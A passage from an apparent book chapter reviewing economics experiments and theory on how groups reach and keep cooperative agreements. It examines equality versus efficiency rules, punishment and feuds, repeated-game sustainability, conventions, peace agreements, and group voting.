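Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020), in *Covenants before the swords*, studied this choice with a four-player public goods game. Each player starts a round with 20 units. A unit in the shared account pays 0.6 to each of two high-return members and 0.3 to each of two low-return members, or 1.8 in all. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20 and the group has 80. The table shows three plans the group might agree on. The last column gives what a member gains by contributing nothing while the others comply.

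| Plan | Contributions (each high-return, each low-return member) | Earnings (same order) | Group total | Gain from defecting (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rule | 20, 20 | 48, 24 | 144 | 8, 14 |
| A compromise | 20, 12 | 38.4, 27.2 | 131.2 | 8, 8.4 |
| Equality rule | 20, 5 | 30, 30 | 120 | 8, 3.5 |

A group that chooses the equality rule instead of the efficiency rule gives up 24 units, more than a third of the 64 it could gain by cooperating fully.

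The members have little reason to argue about what the high-return members should contribute. If both high-return members contribute one more unit, each of them gains 0.2 and each low-return member gains 0.6. But if both low-return members contribute one more unit, each of them loses 0.4 while each high-return member gains 1.2. The members therefore disagree about how much the low-return members should contribute.

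Equal agreements may last longer in this game even if nobody cares about equality. A low-return member gains 14 by breaking an agreement on the efficiency rule but only 3.5 by breaking one on the equality rule. As with the modest agreements discussed earlier, someone who dislikes breaking her word may therefore keep the equal agreement and break the efficient one.

A low-return member also has less to fear from other people's defections under the equality rule. If one high-return member contributes nothing, each low-return member loses 6. This leaves her with 24 under the equality rule but 18 under the efficiency rule, which is less than she would have earned without any agreement.

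### What the groups agreed

Koch and colleagues ran the game with 204 students in Tilburg and Abu Dhabi, who stayed in the same groups for 20 rounds. To make the inequality easier to accept, they gave the high returns to the two members of each group who had done best in a ten-minute encryption task. Some groups could chat online before rounds one, four and seven.

In some groups, members could also punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. A member could pay one unit to deduct as much as she liked from the others' earnings for that round. Those she punished could then retaliate, and this continued until nobody wanted to punish or nobody had any earnings left to lose.

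Three coders read the chats and looked for agreements, either explicit or implied by a lack of disagreement. Groups that could punish reached an agreement in 87% of chats and groups that could not in 81%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference in adherence was larger, with all four members following the plan exactly until the next chat, three rounds later, in 81% of cases with punishment and 56% without.

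Even the lower figure is high for a whole group, because keeping an agreement for three rounds took twelve correct choices. If those choices were independent, members must have kept their word about 95% of the time.

The next table shows what groups did after reaching an agreement. The last column comes from groups that could punish from the start but could not chat until round 11.

| Plan followed for three rounds | Chat and punishment | Chat only | Chat after ten rounds of punishment |
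|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rule | 14% | 15% | 35% |
| Compromise | 45% | 27% | 21% |
| Equality rule | 21% | 15% | 30% |
| No consistent plan | 19% | 44% | 14% |

When groups could chat and punish from the start, about 80% of their agreements fell short of full efficiency, usually because the agreements let low-return members contribute less. In the first ten rounds, these groups earned an average of 31.5 units per member, well below the possible 36 and only slightly above the 30 that members would have earned under the equality rule. Groups that could only chat earned 29.0. Groups that could only punish contributed about as much as chat-only groups but earned 24.3 because they lost so much to punishment.

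Members seldom had to carry out the threat of punishment once they had agreed. In groups with an agreement, each member deducted 0.22 units per round on average, about 95% less than the 4.13 units in groups without one. The agreement may not explain the whole difference, because people who agree easily probably have less reason to punish one another. The comparison also relies on only about six chats that ended without an agreement.

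A better test compares all the groups that could chat, including those that reached no agreement, with all the groups that could not. Members deducted 0.68 units per round when they could chat and 5.42 when they could not, so being able to chat greatly reduced punishment.

### Which agreements did members break?

Groups failed to keep 44% of chat-only agreements, but that figure covers agreements of every kind, so it does not show whether equal ones lasted longer. Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2015) offer some evidence in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*. They put students in Lyon into groups of six, in which each contributed unit paid 0.4 to each of three members and 0.2 to each of the other three. The payoffs match those in Koch and colleagues' game. Under the efficiency rule, the first three members earn 48 each and the others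 24. Under the equality rule, the first three contribute 20 each and the others 5, and everyone earns 30. Members could not punish one another, but they could give reward points, each of which cost the giver 0.5 units and gave the recipient 1.5.

Seventeen of these groups could chat before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16. In the first chat, four agreed on the equality rule and seven on the efficiency rule. The next table shows how many choices in rounds 1 to 5 met the agreed amount.

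| Rule agreed in the first chat | High-return members | Low-return members |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 35 of 60 (58%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Efficiency | 69 of 105 (66%) | 60 of 105 (57%) |

Low-return members kept equal agreements far more often than efficient ones, but high-return members did not. This is roughly what we would expect if members were more likely to break an agreement when they gained more by doing so. A low-return member gains 4 by breaking the equal agreement and 16 by breaking the efficient one, while a high-return member gains 12 either way. Ideas of fairness could produce a similar pattern if each type of member felt more bound by the rule that favoured them. There were also so few groups that one or two whose agreements broke down early could account for much of the difference.

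But the temptation to defect doesn't fully explain why members broke efficient agreements so often. In six other groups that could chat, every member received 0.3 per unit and so could gain 14 by contributing nothing instead of all 20 units, yet members contributed 19.6 units on average. Low-return members in the unequal groups could gain only slightly more, 16, but they broke the efficient agreement in 43% of their choices.

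They may have resented the inequality, but they also had less to lose if cooperation collapsed. Full contribution paid them only 4 units more than no cooperation, compared with 16 for members of the identical groups.

Agreements on the equality rule also seem to have lasted longer than agreements on the efficiency rule. All four groups that first agreed on the equality rule were still following it, judging by their typical contributions from round 6 to round 19. Of the seven that first agreed on the efficiency rule, four stayed with it. One moved to a compromise, one let its low-return members contribute nothing, and cooperation in the third broke down in round 15. This is weak evidence, because if both kinds of agreement were equally durable, all three changes would occur among the seven efficiency-rule groups about one time in five.

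Of the 17 groups, six settled on the equality rule, four on the efficiency rule and five on something in between. Being able to chat raised average contributions from 7.0 to 14.0 units in the unequal groups and from 5.4 to 19.6 in the identical ones.

A group that wanted equal earnings had little to gain from contributing everything and then using rewards to compensate the low-return members, though Gangadharan and colleagues find it puzzling that groups did not do this. A low-return member earned 24 under full contribution and could receive at most 20 in rewards, so no equal division could give each member more than 44. If the group instead followed the equality rule and everyone exchanged rewards, each member could earn 43.3. Most groups gave both types of member similar rewards.

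### Fairness or bargaining?

Koch and colleagues conclude that groups fell short of efficiency because many people care about equality. Self-interest is a simpler explanation for part of the result. A low-return member who cares only about money also prefers 30 to 24, and she can refuse to agree until the others ask less of her.

A standard prediction in bargaining theory, due to John Nash, is that two sides settle where the product of their gains is largest. In Koch and colleagues' game, this happens when each low-return member contributes about 13 units, and the high-return members then earn 40 each and the low-return members about 27. Selfish bargainers could therefore reach a compromise much like the one in the table. The equality rule is harder to explain by self-interest, because under it the high-return members give up another 10 units each.

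The low-return members' own earnings seem to matter. Reuben and Riedl also ran their game with punishment but no talking. The low-benefit members in their unequal groups lose nothing by contributing everything, unlike Koch and colleagues' low-return members. In four of ten unequal groups, all members contributed the maximum in at least half of the rounds, about the same share as among groups of identical members (five of eleven).

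In Koch and colleagues' game, where the efficiency rule costs each low-return member 6 units, groups that could punish but not talk followed the rule only 11% of the time. The game also differs from Reuben and Riedl's in other ways. For example, Reuben and Riedl's members could not retaliate, and full contribution left a gap of 15 units between them, compared with 24 in Koch and colleagues' game.

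Some evidence also suggests that people on the favoured side care about equality. After the game in Lyon, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that everyone should ideally earn about the same. In unequal groups, high-return members averaged 4.1 and low-return members 5.1. But in the groups that followed the equality rule, all members together averaged 6.1. The high-return members in those groups must have averaged at least 5.1, since the low-return members could not have averaged more than 7. They may have come to approve of the rule because their group was following it, but their answers suggest that they had not accepted it only under pressure.

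### Not knowing what others think is fair

Suppose a low-return member contributes 5 units because she assumes everyone wants equal earnings. A high-return member who thinks everyone should contribute 20 takes her for a free-rider and punishes her. She sees this as unjust and retaliates. Neither meant to exploit the other, and if they had talked first, they would at least have known they disagreed.

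Koch and colleagues use *ex-ante* normative conflict to mean uncertainty about what others consider fair, and *ex-post* normative conflict to mean disagreement that remains when members know one another's views. Talking can remove the uncertainty, but it may leave a disagreement that only a compromise can settle.

Their model of the game includes three kinds of people. Some care only about money, and some dislike unequal earnings, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes. Others think that someone with twice the return should earn twice as much, as happens under the efficiency rule (48 and 24). If members can talk but not punish, cooperation in the model fails when a group includes even one selfish person, or two people with conflicting ideas of fairness. If they can also punish, each side has a reason to accept a compromise, as long as neither feels too strongly about its own rule.

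Talk works better than the model predicts. Without any threat of punishment, groups kept more than half of their agreements for three rounds, and many of these were compromises. One likely reason is that the model assumes members do not mind breaking their word, while many real people do.

Members of groups that cannot talk have to infer what others think is fair from what those others contribute and whom they punish. Reuben and Riedl estimated which ratio of contributions best explained when members punished one another. In groups with unequal benefits, high-benefit members punished as if everyone should contribute equally. Low-benefit members punished as if high-benefit members should contribute twice as much as low-benefit members, which would equalise earnings. Each side seemed to enforce the rule that suited it better. But the estimate for low-benefit members is uncertain, because it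 comes from groups that did not reach full efficiency, and including the other groups moves it towards equal contributions.

This conflict did not arise in another set of Reuben and Riedl's groups, where one member had 40 points and the other two had 20 each, but all three benefited equally from the shared account. The richer member contributed about 28 points on average and the others about 15 each. Richer and poorer members alike punished as if the richer member owed roughly twice as much. Members seem to have found a rule they could all accept when they differed in wealth, but not when they differed in how much they benefited.

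Conflict over fairness can make punishment very costly. Researchers call it a feud when one member punishes another, the target retaliates, and the original punisher strikes again. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) compared groups with equal and unequal returns. Koch and colleagues report that punishment in that experiment was about three times as likely to start a feud when returns were unequal. The possibility of a feud kept people cooperating, but Nikiforakis and colleagues found that the cost of the feuds cancelled out everything the groups gained from that cooperation.

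Those groups could not talk, so their feuds may have come from uncertainty, real disagreement or both. Koch and colleagues' comparison suggests that uncertainty was the larger cause. In the first ten rounds, the 18 groups that could only punish had 29 feuds, while the 16 groups that could also chat had 6. However, people who chat also make promises and get to know one another, so the difference does not measure the effect of uncertainty alone.

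### Why talk before punishing?

Koch and colleagues tested whether talking can also end feuds. Groups that had previously only been able to punish each other were allowed to chat before rounds 11, 14 and 17. Average contributions rose from 11.9 to 15.4 units and earnings from 24.3 to 29.7. But half of the 18 groups had already had a feud, and only 44% of these made an explicit agreement that lasted through the second half, compared with 88% of the groups without a feud.

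Members of the groups with a history of feuding also kept punishing, deducting 6.21 units per round on average in the second half, compared with 0.29 in the other groups. Groups that failed to keep an agreement in place throughout the second half earned 20.3 units per member, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Groups that kept one throughout earned 32.4, slightly more than the groups that had talked from the start.

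A feud may make people too angry to bargain or convince them that the other side will never be reasonable. But the comparison cannot establish that feuds prevent agreements, because stubborn members could cause both the feud and the later failure to agree. With nine groups on each side, the percentages correspond to four agreements against eight. If the researchers also count implicit agreements, the gap narrows to 55% against 88% and is no longer statistically significant. Groups that started to chat late still reached some agreement in 80% of their chats, compared with 87% for groups that had chatted from the start.

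Comparing all the groups that could talk early with all those that could talk only late gives stronger evidence for talking early, because it does not depend on who happened to feud. Over the full 20 rounds, members who could talk early deducted 0.51 units per round and earned 31.7, while those who could talk only late deducted 4.31 and earned 27.0. Average contributions did not differ significantly.

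Early agreements also held after groups could no longer talk. When Koch and colleagues switched off the chat in round 11, the groups that had talked from the start kept contributing about 15 units on average. They punished even less than before and had no further feuds.

Punishment was unusually easy in this experiment. Everyone could see exactly what each member had contributed, and any amount of punishment in a round cost a single unit. An agreement that depends on the threat of punishment would be harder to enforce among farmers who cannot tell which of them defected, or who would lose far more than a small fee by accusing a neighbour.

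## Do equal arrangements last longer?

Members who cannot punish one another can still respond to a defection by abandoning the agreement. They don't need to know who defected, because a shortfall in the shared account shows that somebody did. The threat of abandonment can keep members cooperating if they don't know which round will be the last and each would lose more from the end of cooperation than they would gain by defecting.

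### What each member stands to lose

Suppose a group plays the same game repeatedly, and after the first defection nobody contributes again. Let *s* be what a member earns per round while the agreement holds, *d* what she earns in the round when she defects, and *p* what she earns in each round after that. Let δ be the weight she gives to the next round compared with the current one. If she doesn't mind waiting for her money, δ is the chance that there will be another round.

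Keeping the agreement is worth *s* + δ*s* + δ²*s* and so on, which adds up to *s*/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth *d* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). A member who cares only about money therefore keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ (*d* − *s*)/(*d* − *p*).

The top of the fraction is what she gains by defecting once. The bottom is that gain plus *s* − *p*, the amount she then loses in every later round.

When the four identical farmers agree to contribute 20 each, the required δ is (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), or 0.5. In the unequal agreement, where the fourth farmer contributes 20 and the others 10, she earns 20 whether the agreement holds or collapses. Defecting earns her 32 for one round, so she would need a δ of (32 − 20)/(32 − 20), or 1. She gains 12 in that round by defecting from either agreement, but the collapse that follows reduces her later earnings only if the agreement was equal.

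The next table applies the condition to Koch and colleagues' game, in which two of the four members get twice the return of the other two. It assumes that all four care only about their own money.

| Contributions (each high-return, each low-return member) | δ needed by high-return members | δ needed by low-return members |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 (efficiency rule) | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 20, 12 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
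| 20, 7.7 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 20, 5 (equality rule) | 0.44 | 0.26 |

An agreement lasts only if the member who needs the highest δ to keep it does so. That minimum δ is 0.44 under the equality rule and 0.78 under the efficiency rule, so the equality rule is easier to sustain. If δ is the chance of another round, selfish members can sustain the equality rule when they expect to play at least about 1.8 rounds in all, and the efficiency rule when they expect at least about 4.5.

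The equality rule is still not the sturdiest plan. If each low-return member contributes *x* and the others contribute 20, high-return members need a δ of at least 8/(12 + 1.2*x*) and low-return members need at least 0.7*x*/(12 + 0.3*x*). The two requirements are equal when *x* is about 7.7, which is where the plan requires the least patience. High-return members then earn 33.2 and low-return members 28.9. Any plan in which low-return members contribute between 5 and 9.4 units requires no more patience than the equality rule.

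The condition also fits how often members kept their agreements in the Lyon experiment, where groups of six chatted before choosing a rule.

| Members and agreed rule | δ needed | Choices that met the agreed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Low-return, equality | 0.29 | 90% |
| High-return, efficiency | 0.30 | 66% |
| High-return, equality | 0.55 | 58% |
| Low-return, efficiency | 0.80 | 57% |

Adherence falls as the required δ rises, but the first two rows have almost the same required δ and very different adherence, so something else must matter too. The figures come from only eleven groups, and the condition strictly applies only when nobody knows which round is last.

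### When equal earnings are the weaker arrangement

Equal earnings can also make an agreement easier to break. In a game from *Inequality, social norms and cooperation* (Teyssier and Wieczorek, 2023), a richer player starts each round with 20 units and a poorer one with 10. Each contributes everything or keeps it. If both contribute, an equal split gives them 24 each, while a proportional split gives them 32 and 16. If cooperation ends, they go back to 20 and 10, so the richer player loses 4 units a round under the equal split and 12 under the proportional one.

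Under the equal split, the richer player gains 4 by defecting once and loses only 4 in each later round, so she needs a δ of at least 0.5 to keep the agreement. The poorer player needs 0.125. Under the proportional split, both need 0.25. The proportional split is easier to sustain because the richer player does well without an agreement, so equal earnings leave her little to lose by defecting. In Koch and colleagues' game, by contrast, every player earns the same 20 units without an agreement.

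Teyssier and Wieczorek tested this game on 500 people in the United States, who chose their strategies online. They met random partners from a group of 50, and each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another. When everyone started with the same amount, 51% chose always to cooperate and 11% chose always to defect. When starting amounts differed, 34% chose always to cooperate under the equal split and 33% under the proportional one, while 24% chose always to defect under either split.

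How the players divided the gains therefore made little difference, perhaps because a 95% chance of continuing was enough to sustain cooperation either way. The unequal starting amounts seem to have weakened the belief that people ought to cooperate. In equal groups, 78% of participants thought so, compared with 63% and 58% in the two kinds of unequal group. However, only 100 of the 500 participants were in equal groups, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly.

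All these calculations assume that members would carry out their threat to stop cooperating. Once the others have stopped, no member gains by contributing alone. But all of them would gain by agreeing to start again, and a member who foresees this has less to fear from defecting. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, find a similar weakness in a model of consensus decisions, where members who can propose milder terms may prefer doing so to punishing.

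### Fairness as a way to choose

If δ is high enough, many agreements pass the test. When δ is 0.8, all four plans in the first table can last, and so can a state in which nobody contributes. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) regards fairness as a way to choose among such equilibria. He argues that our ancestors had to coordinate before they had enough language to bargain, and that shared standards of fairness let them coordinate without bargaining.

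On this view, fairness cannot sustain an agreement that members gain by breaking. If δ were 0.6, a fairness norm could lead selfish members to follow the equality rule or a compromise, but it could not keep them to the efficiency rule.

Binmore's argument depends on people dealing with one another indefinitely, having time to learn by trial and error, and being able to watch one another easily. The economist Herbert Gintis objected that monitoring and punishment burden the people who do them. Binmore replied that neighbours in a close-knit society watch one another anyway, and that people who go on treating an offender as one of the group risk losing their own standing.

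One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants recognised it as *harambee*, the custom of collecting contributions for village projects such as schools. The Orma contributed generously although the game had no punishment for free-riding. Ensminger suggests they did so because they were used to *harambee*, which does punish it. She also reported that national and cross-regional *harambee* collections are corrupt, as one would expect if the custom depends on neighbours watching one another.

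Another critic, Paul Seabright, pointed out that people could settle on an equilibrium just as well through self-interested bargaining. Binmore agrees, and adds that they often do in modern business. He thinks people now rely on fairness mainly where they cannot negotiate or where negotiating wouldn't be worth the trouble. A group that can talk at length may therefore need fairness less.

### Why equal division might outlast other customs

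Binmore's account explains why a group might use some standard of fairness, but not why the standard should be equal shares. The economist H. Peyton Young offered a reason in the 1990s. Young describes a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing" (quoted in Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger, 2024, *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*). He asked which convention for dividing money would last longest if people usually responded sensibly to what others had done recently but occasionally made mistakes.

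In a simplified example, two people from different groups each demand a share of 100 units, in steps of 10. If the demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing. Suppose the custom is 70 for one side and 30 for the other, and a fraction *q* of the poorer side mistakenly demand 40. A member of the richer side who insists on 70 gets 70(1 − *q*) on average, while one who settles for 60 always gets 60. She does better by settling once *q* exceeds 1/7, or about 14%.

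If members of the richer side mistakenly demand 80 instead, a member of the poorer side chooses between an expected 30(1 − *q*) and a certain 20. She gives way only when *q* exceeds a third. The richer side yields more easily because 10 units are a smaller part of its share. An unequal custom therefore tends to drift towards equality. A 50–50 custom is the hardest to dislodge in this example, because more than 20% of the other side must make such a mistake before anyone gives way.

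The argument assumes that mistakes are rare and independent, that both sides value money alike, and that they know the same amount about past bargains. If one side is more afraid of ending up with nothing, the most durable division shifts in the other side's favour. Young's general result is close to Nash's bargaining solution, so if the argument extends to games like Koch and colleagues', a compromise should last longer than equal earnings.

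Mistakes may also take a very long time to accumulate. Barr and colleagues cite theoretical work in which unequal conventions last a long time even when they are inefficient.

### Can growing inequality break a custom?

Barr and colleagues tested what happens when an existing custom becomes more unequal. They divided 416 students in Nottingham into 30 "societies", each with a green and a yellow group of about seven people. In each of 100 rounds, every student played a version of the pump game with a random member of the other group. The students could not communicate, so any custom was a settled habit, not an explicit agreement.

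To measure how settled a custom was, the researchers calculated the gap between the two groups in how often they made the better-paid choice. The gap is 1 if one group always makes it and the other never does, and 0 if both make it equally often. In rounds 46 to 50, the gap averaged 0.81 in societies where the two choices paid 75 and 50, but 0.45 where they paid 100 and 25.

The payoffs then changed in most societies. The last column shows how the average gap changed from rounds 21–50 to rounds 51–100.

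| Payoffs in rounds 1–50 | Payoffs in rounds 51–100 | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and 50 | Gradually to 125 and 0 | −0.22 |
| 75 and 50 | Gradually to 175 and 50 | −0.15 |
| 75 and 50 | 100 and 25 at once | −0.23 |
| 100 and 25 | 75 and 50 | +0.21 |
| 100 and 25 | No change | +0.10 |

Growing inequality weakened the custom, though the evidence is less strong in the second row, where the worse-paid group lost nothing in absolute terms. The worse-paid group usually broke the custom first. More than 20% of its members broke it even when nobody in the better-paid group did, while members of the better-paid group rarely broke it until about 60% of the worse-paid group had.

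As in the Istanbul experiment, doubt about one's partner could explain this just as well as envy could. A selfish member of the worse-paid group needs to be 60% sure of her partner when the payoffs are 75 and 50, but 80% sure when they are 100 and 25. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that a model in which nobody dislikes inequality might make similar predictions.

A custom's history also affected how well it survived. Societies that jumped from payoffs of 75 and 50 to 100 and 25 fell into disorder but then recovered, and their gap averaged 0.74 in the last 30 rounds, compared with 0.45 in societies that had faced 100 and 25 from the start. The payoffs in those rounds were identical, so the earlier habit seems to have helped people coordinate. Of the six societies that went through the sudden change, three returned to their old custom, two reversed it so that the original winners and losers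 swapped places, and one remained in disorder.

### Unequal luck

Inequality can damage cooperation even when it doesn't affect what anyone can earn in future. Camera, Deck and Porter (2019), in *Do Economic Inequalities Affect Long-Run Cooperation & Prosperity?*, had 256 people play in groups of four, again without communication. In each round, a computer paired them off and randomly made one member of each pair the donor. The donor could keep 6 points and leave her partner with 4, or keep nothing and give her partner 25. Each game lasted at least 15 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after every round.

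Helping costs a donor 6 points. A player earns an average of 12.5 points per round if everyone helps and 5 if nobody does, so she loses 7.5 points a round when cooperation ends. The required δ is therefore 6/(6 + 7.5), or 0.44, well below the actual 0.75. Past luck doesn't affect this threshold, but it can make earnings very unequal. After six rounds in which everyone helped, a player who received help five times would have 125 points, while one who received it once would have 25.

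Donors who had been unlucky were about 6 to 9 percentage points less likely to help, even though they could not see how lucky anyone else had been. When Camera and colleagues showed donors how often each member had been a recipient, helping fell from 57% to 48% (p = 0.06). The number of groups in which everyone always helped fell from 10 to 2 out of 80. Among donors who had not yet seen anyone else refuse, helping fell from 78% to 55%.

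Unlucky donors were especially unwilling to help recipients who had been luckier. Refusing immediately narrowed the gap between them, but it left the donor worse off later, because the others helped less in response for the rest of the game.

The effect on average cooperation is uncertain. When donors saw the members' total earnings, with or without their past roles, about half helped, which was not significantly below 57%. Each version of the experiment had only four sessions, too few to settle the question with a test that treats each session as one observation. The groups had also never agreed to ignore luck. An explicit agreement to do so might have changed how the unlucky members behaved, but the experiment did not test this.

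### Habits of equality

People who favour equality may still have to choose between equal earnings and equal chances. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, studied this choice with 144 students in Arizona. In each round, two players each chose to insist or yield. If only one insisted, she won a prize and the other got nothing. Otherwise both lost a point. Partners stayed together for dozens of rounds but could not talk.

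Suppose one player's prize is 30 and the other's is 10. Over four rounds, the pair could do any of the following:

| Arrangement | Earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The player with the smaller prize wins three times out of four | 30, 30 | 60 |
| They take turns | 60, 20 | 80 |
| The player with the larger prize always wins | 120, 0 | 120 |

When the prizes were unequal, 18% of pairs settled on equal earnings, 23% on taking turns and 5% on the largest total. About half either settled on none of these or always favoured the smaller prize. Players with the larger prize tended to signal that they wanted to take turns, while those with the smaller prize held out for equal earnings.

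One pair began taking turns within three rounds. This gave both players equal chances, but the player with the smaller prize later broke the pattern. After a period of conflict, they settled on equal earnings.

Past experience influenced which kind of equality people chose. Some students began with equal prizes that gradually became unequal. In their unequal games, 34% of pairs took turns and 14% equalised earnings. Others began with one prize five times as large as the other, and the difference gradually shrank. Of those pairs, 12% took turns and 22% equalised earnings. Taking turns gives equal earnings as long as the prizes are equal, and many pairs seem to have kept taking turns out of habit after the prizes became unequal.

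### Peace agreements

The best evidence on how explicit agreements fare over years comes from civil wars. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin studied 16 agreements, from Zimbabwe in 1980 to Sierra Leone in 1996. Coders rated how central the principles of equality, proportionality, compensation for past losses, and need were to each agreement's terms, from 0 (absent) to 2 (at the heart of the agreement). Two coders' total scores for each agreement correlated at 0.87.

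The researchers measured durability mainly with a scale by George Downs and Stephen Stedman, which classed each agreement as a failure, a partial success or a success. Equality correlated with durability at 0.76. None of the other three principles correlated with it above 0.16.

Easier conflicts may have produced both more equal terms and more durable agreements. Downs and Stedman also rated each conflict's difficulty from 0 to 8, counting obstacles such as hostile neighbouring states and valuable resources that the fighters could seize. The next table groups the agreements by Druckman and Albin's equality scores.

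| Equality score | Agreements | Success, partial success, failure | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Guatemala, Mozambique, Namibia, Zimbabwe | 4, 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| 1.33 to 1.67 | Bosnia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Lebanon, Nicaragua, one in Angola | 1, 4, 1 | 3.7 |
| 0 to 1 | Liberia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Sri Lanka, another in Angola | 0, 1, 5 | 5.0 |

Easier conflicts did tend to get more equal terms. If we leave out Rwanda, as the researchers did, difficulty and equality correlate at −0.49. But difficulty explains only part of the link between equality and durability, which still correlate at 0.67 when difficulty is held constant. For example, Zimbabwe's agreement and the two in Angola all had a difficulty score of 4. Zimbabwe's had the highest possible equality score and succeeded, while both of Angola's scored lower and failed.

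Druckman and Albin changed the data in two ways after looking for cases that did not fit. They dropped Rwanda, where an agreement with many provisions for justice had failed, because they judged that its president had signed under pressure. They also downgraded El Salvador from a success to a partial success because the promised economic and social reforms had not happened. Both changes favoured their hypothesis about justice in general, but undoing them lowers the correlation between equality and durability only slightly, to about 0.73.

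A larger problem is that equal terms may be a sign that peace was already likely to last, rather than the reason it lasted. Leaders who have already decided to stop fighting may be readier to share power, and a side that expects to win the next war has little reason to accept equality. The difficulty score does not measure whether leaders had decided to stop fighting or whether a side expected to win. With so few agreements, a handful of unusual cases could also change the result.

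The kind of equality seems to matter as well. *Equality Matters* (Albin and Druckman, 2012) again found that agreements based on equality lasted longer, while those based on other principles of fair division did not. *Drivers of Durable Peace* (Wagner and Druckman, 2016) reports that this study linked durability to equal treatment and shared political authority. Agreements that required both sides to disarm equally were no more durable than others, or even less so. This may be because a side that has disarmed is in great danger if the other side cheats.

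Some agreements last without fair terms because both sides dread the alternative. Druckman and Albin describe the 1994 ceasefire over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed by Armenia and Azerbaijan, as durable although it largely ignored fair division. The ceasefire followed an offensive that had killed more than 10,000 people, and both sides wanted to avoid further losses. In the repeated-play condition, a low *p* can sustain an agreement even when *s* is unequal or disappointing.

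Peace agreements also differ from the other cases in this section because outsiders often help to enforce them. Wagner and Druckman explain that the Downs and Stedman scale covers about two years and measures whether large-scale violence ended while peacekeepers were present, and whether they could then leave without war resuming. Some agreements in the sample may therefore have survived their first months because of foreign troops, regardless of their terms.

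## Does it matter how the group decided?

Peace agreements with equal terms may also have come from fairer negotiations, so we can't tell from their record whether the terms or the negotiations made them last. Experimenters can separate the two by giving groups the same task and the same rule but different ways of adopting the rule.

The way a group decides could change what members know about one another. Suppose 60% of farmers are willing to repair a channel, and 90% of the willing and 40% of the unwilling vote for a repair plan. A farmer who votes yes is then 77% likely to be willing, and one who votes no is only 20% likely. Consent can also create an obligation, because a member who said yes has given her word. A member who opposed the plan may still accept it if the others listened to her first. Psychologists call the chance to speak before a decision "voice". It is one source of procedural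 fairness, which is how fair people think the decision process was.

These mechanisms should affect different people. Information about others matters to anyone who cooperates only if others do, regardless of how they voted. An obligation created by consent binds only those who consented, and a fair hearing matters most to those who lost the vote.

In *The behavioral support of four group decision processes*, Castore and Murnighan (1976) studied members' support for group decisions, their individual preferences, and how much they agreed with one another. An experimenter has to separate the effects of preferences and agreement from the effect of the procedure, because a group whose members agreed from the start will probably support its decision under any procedure.

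### Deciding together, choosing alone

Earlier experiments found that conversation raises cooperation, but conversation often ends in a decision, and the decision might be what raises it. Hopthrow and Hulbert (2005) examined this in *The Effect of Group Decision Making on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, with 132 psychology students in 22 groups of six. In one version of their game, each member earned 209 points if all six cooperated and 200 if nobody did, while a lone defector earned 220. Students could exchange their points for pens and pencils.

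Each student first privately wrote down what she intended to do. The group then talked and chose one of three plans: everyone cooperates, everyone defects, or something in between. Finally, each student made her real choice alone and anonymously.

In the 11 groups that decided on full cooperation, the share of members who privately chose to cooperate rose from 35% before the discussion to 85% after it. In the ten groups that decided on something else, it rose from 43% to 53%. (One group reached no decision.) The groups that chose cooperation had not been more cooperative beforehand, so their members' initial intentions cannot explain the difference. But the groups made these decisions themselves, and a good discussion could have produced both the decision and the cooperation. Even if each member independently had an 85% chance of cooperating, all six would keep the decision in only about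 37% of groups.

*Decisions, Decisions* (Hopthrow and Abrams, 2011) randomly assigned 270 students to groups of six. Some groups could not talk, some could talk but not decide, and some had to talk and decide. In the first choice afterwards, groups that had only talked cooperated more than those that had not talked, and groups that had also decided cooperated most. About 15 to 20 minutes later, the students made another choice away from their groups. By then, students who had only talked cooperated no more than those who had not been allowed to talk (p = 0.94), while those who had made a decision still cooperated more than either.

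The decision itself may not explain why cooperation lasted. Students learned the result of their first choice before making the second, so those from cooperative groups were also choosing after a better experience. The researchers also analysed individuals rather than groups, which makes the differences look more certain than they are if group members influenced one another.

It is also hard to predict whether a group will decide to cooperate. In Hopthrow and Hulbert's experiment, 8 of 10 groups decided to cooperate when the game had the payoffs above, but only 3 of 11 did when every difference between payoffs was ten times larger. The researchers argued that larger temptations make the cooperative solution look less obviously right. But Hopthrow and Abrams describe payoffs that match the larger ones, and 14 of their 15 groups decided to cooperate.

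### Voting without a conversation

*Voting on a sharing norm in a dictator game* (Vanberg, 2010) tested whether a vote can create an obligation without any discussion. In the game, played in Jena, one person (the dictator) divided €10 and the other had to accept the result. In six of the ten sessions, participants voted on a non-binding rule for how much a dictator should give, before they knew which of them would be dictators. An arrow on the screen pointed at one division, and the group moved it up or down by majority vote until it stayed in place for two rounds. Four sessions settled on giving €5 and two on giving €4.

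| Amount given | No vote (31 dictators) | After a vote (46 dictators) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 37% |
| €1 to €3 | 45% | 24% |
| €4 or €5 | 39% | 39% |

The vote did not make dictators more generous, and more of them gave nothing (p = 0.04). Only 13 of the 46 gave at least as much as their group's rule required. Dictators who had voted did not feel more obliged to share, and they did not think the other person expected more. Their votes did not predict how much they gave.

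Vanberg offers a speculative explanation that fits the missing middle of the table. Suppose someone gets a fixed satisfaction, worth €3.50 to her, from doing what she thinks is right. If her own standard is €3, she gives €3. If the group tells her the right amount is €5, giving that much costs more than the satisfaction is worth, so she gives nothing. This assumes that falling slightly short feels as bad as giving nothing. In Kessler and Leider's model, by contrast, discomfort grows with the shortfall, and a demanding agreement makes people give more even when they break it.

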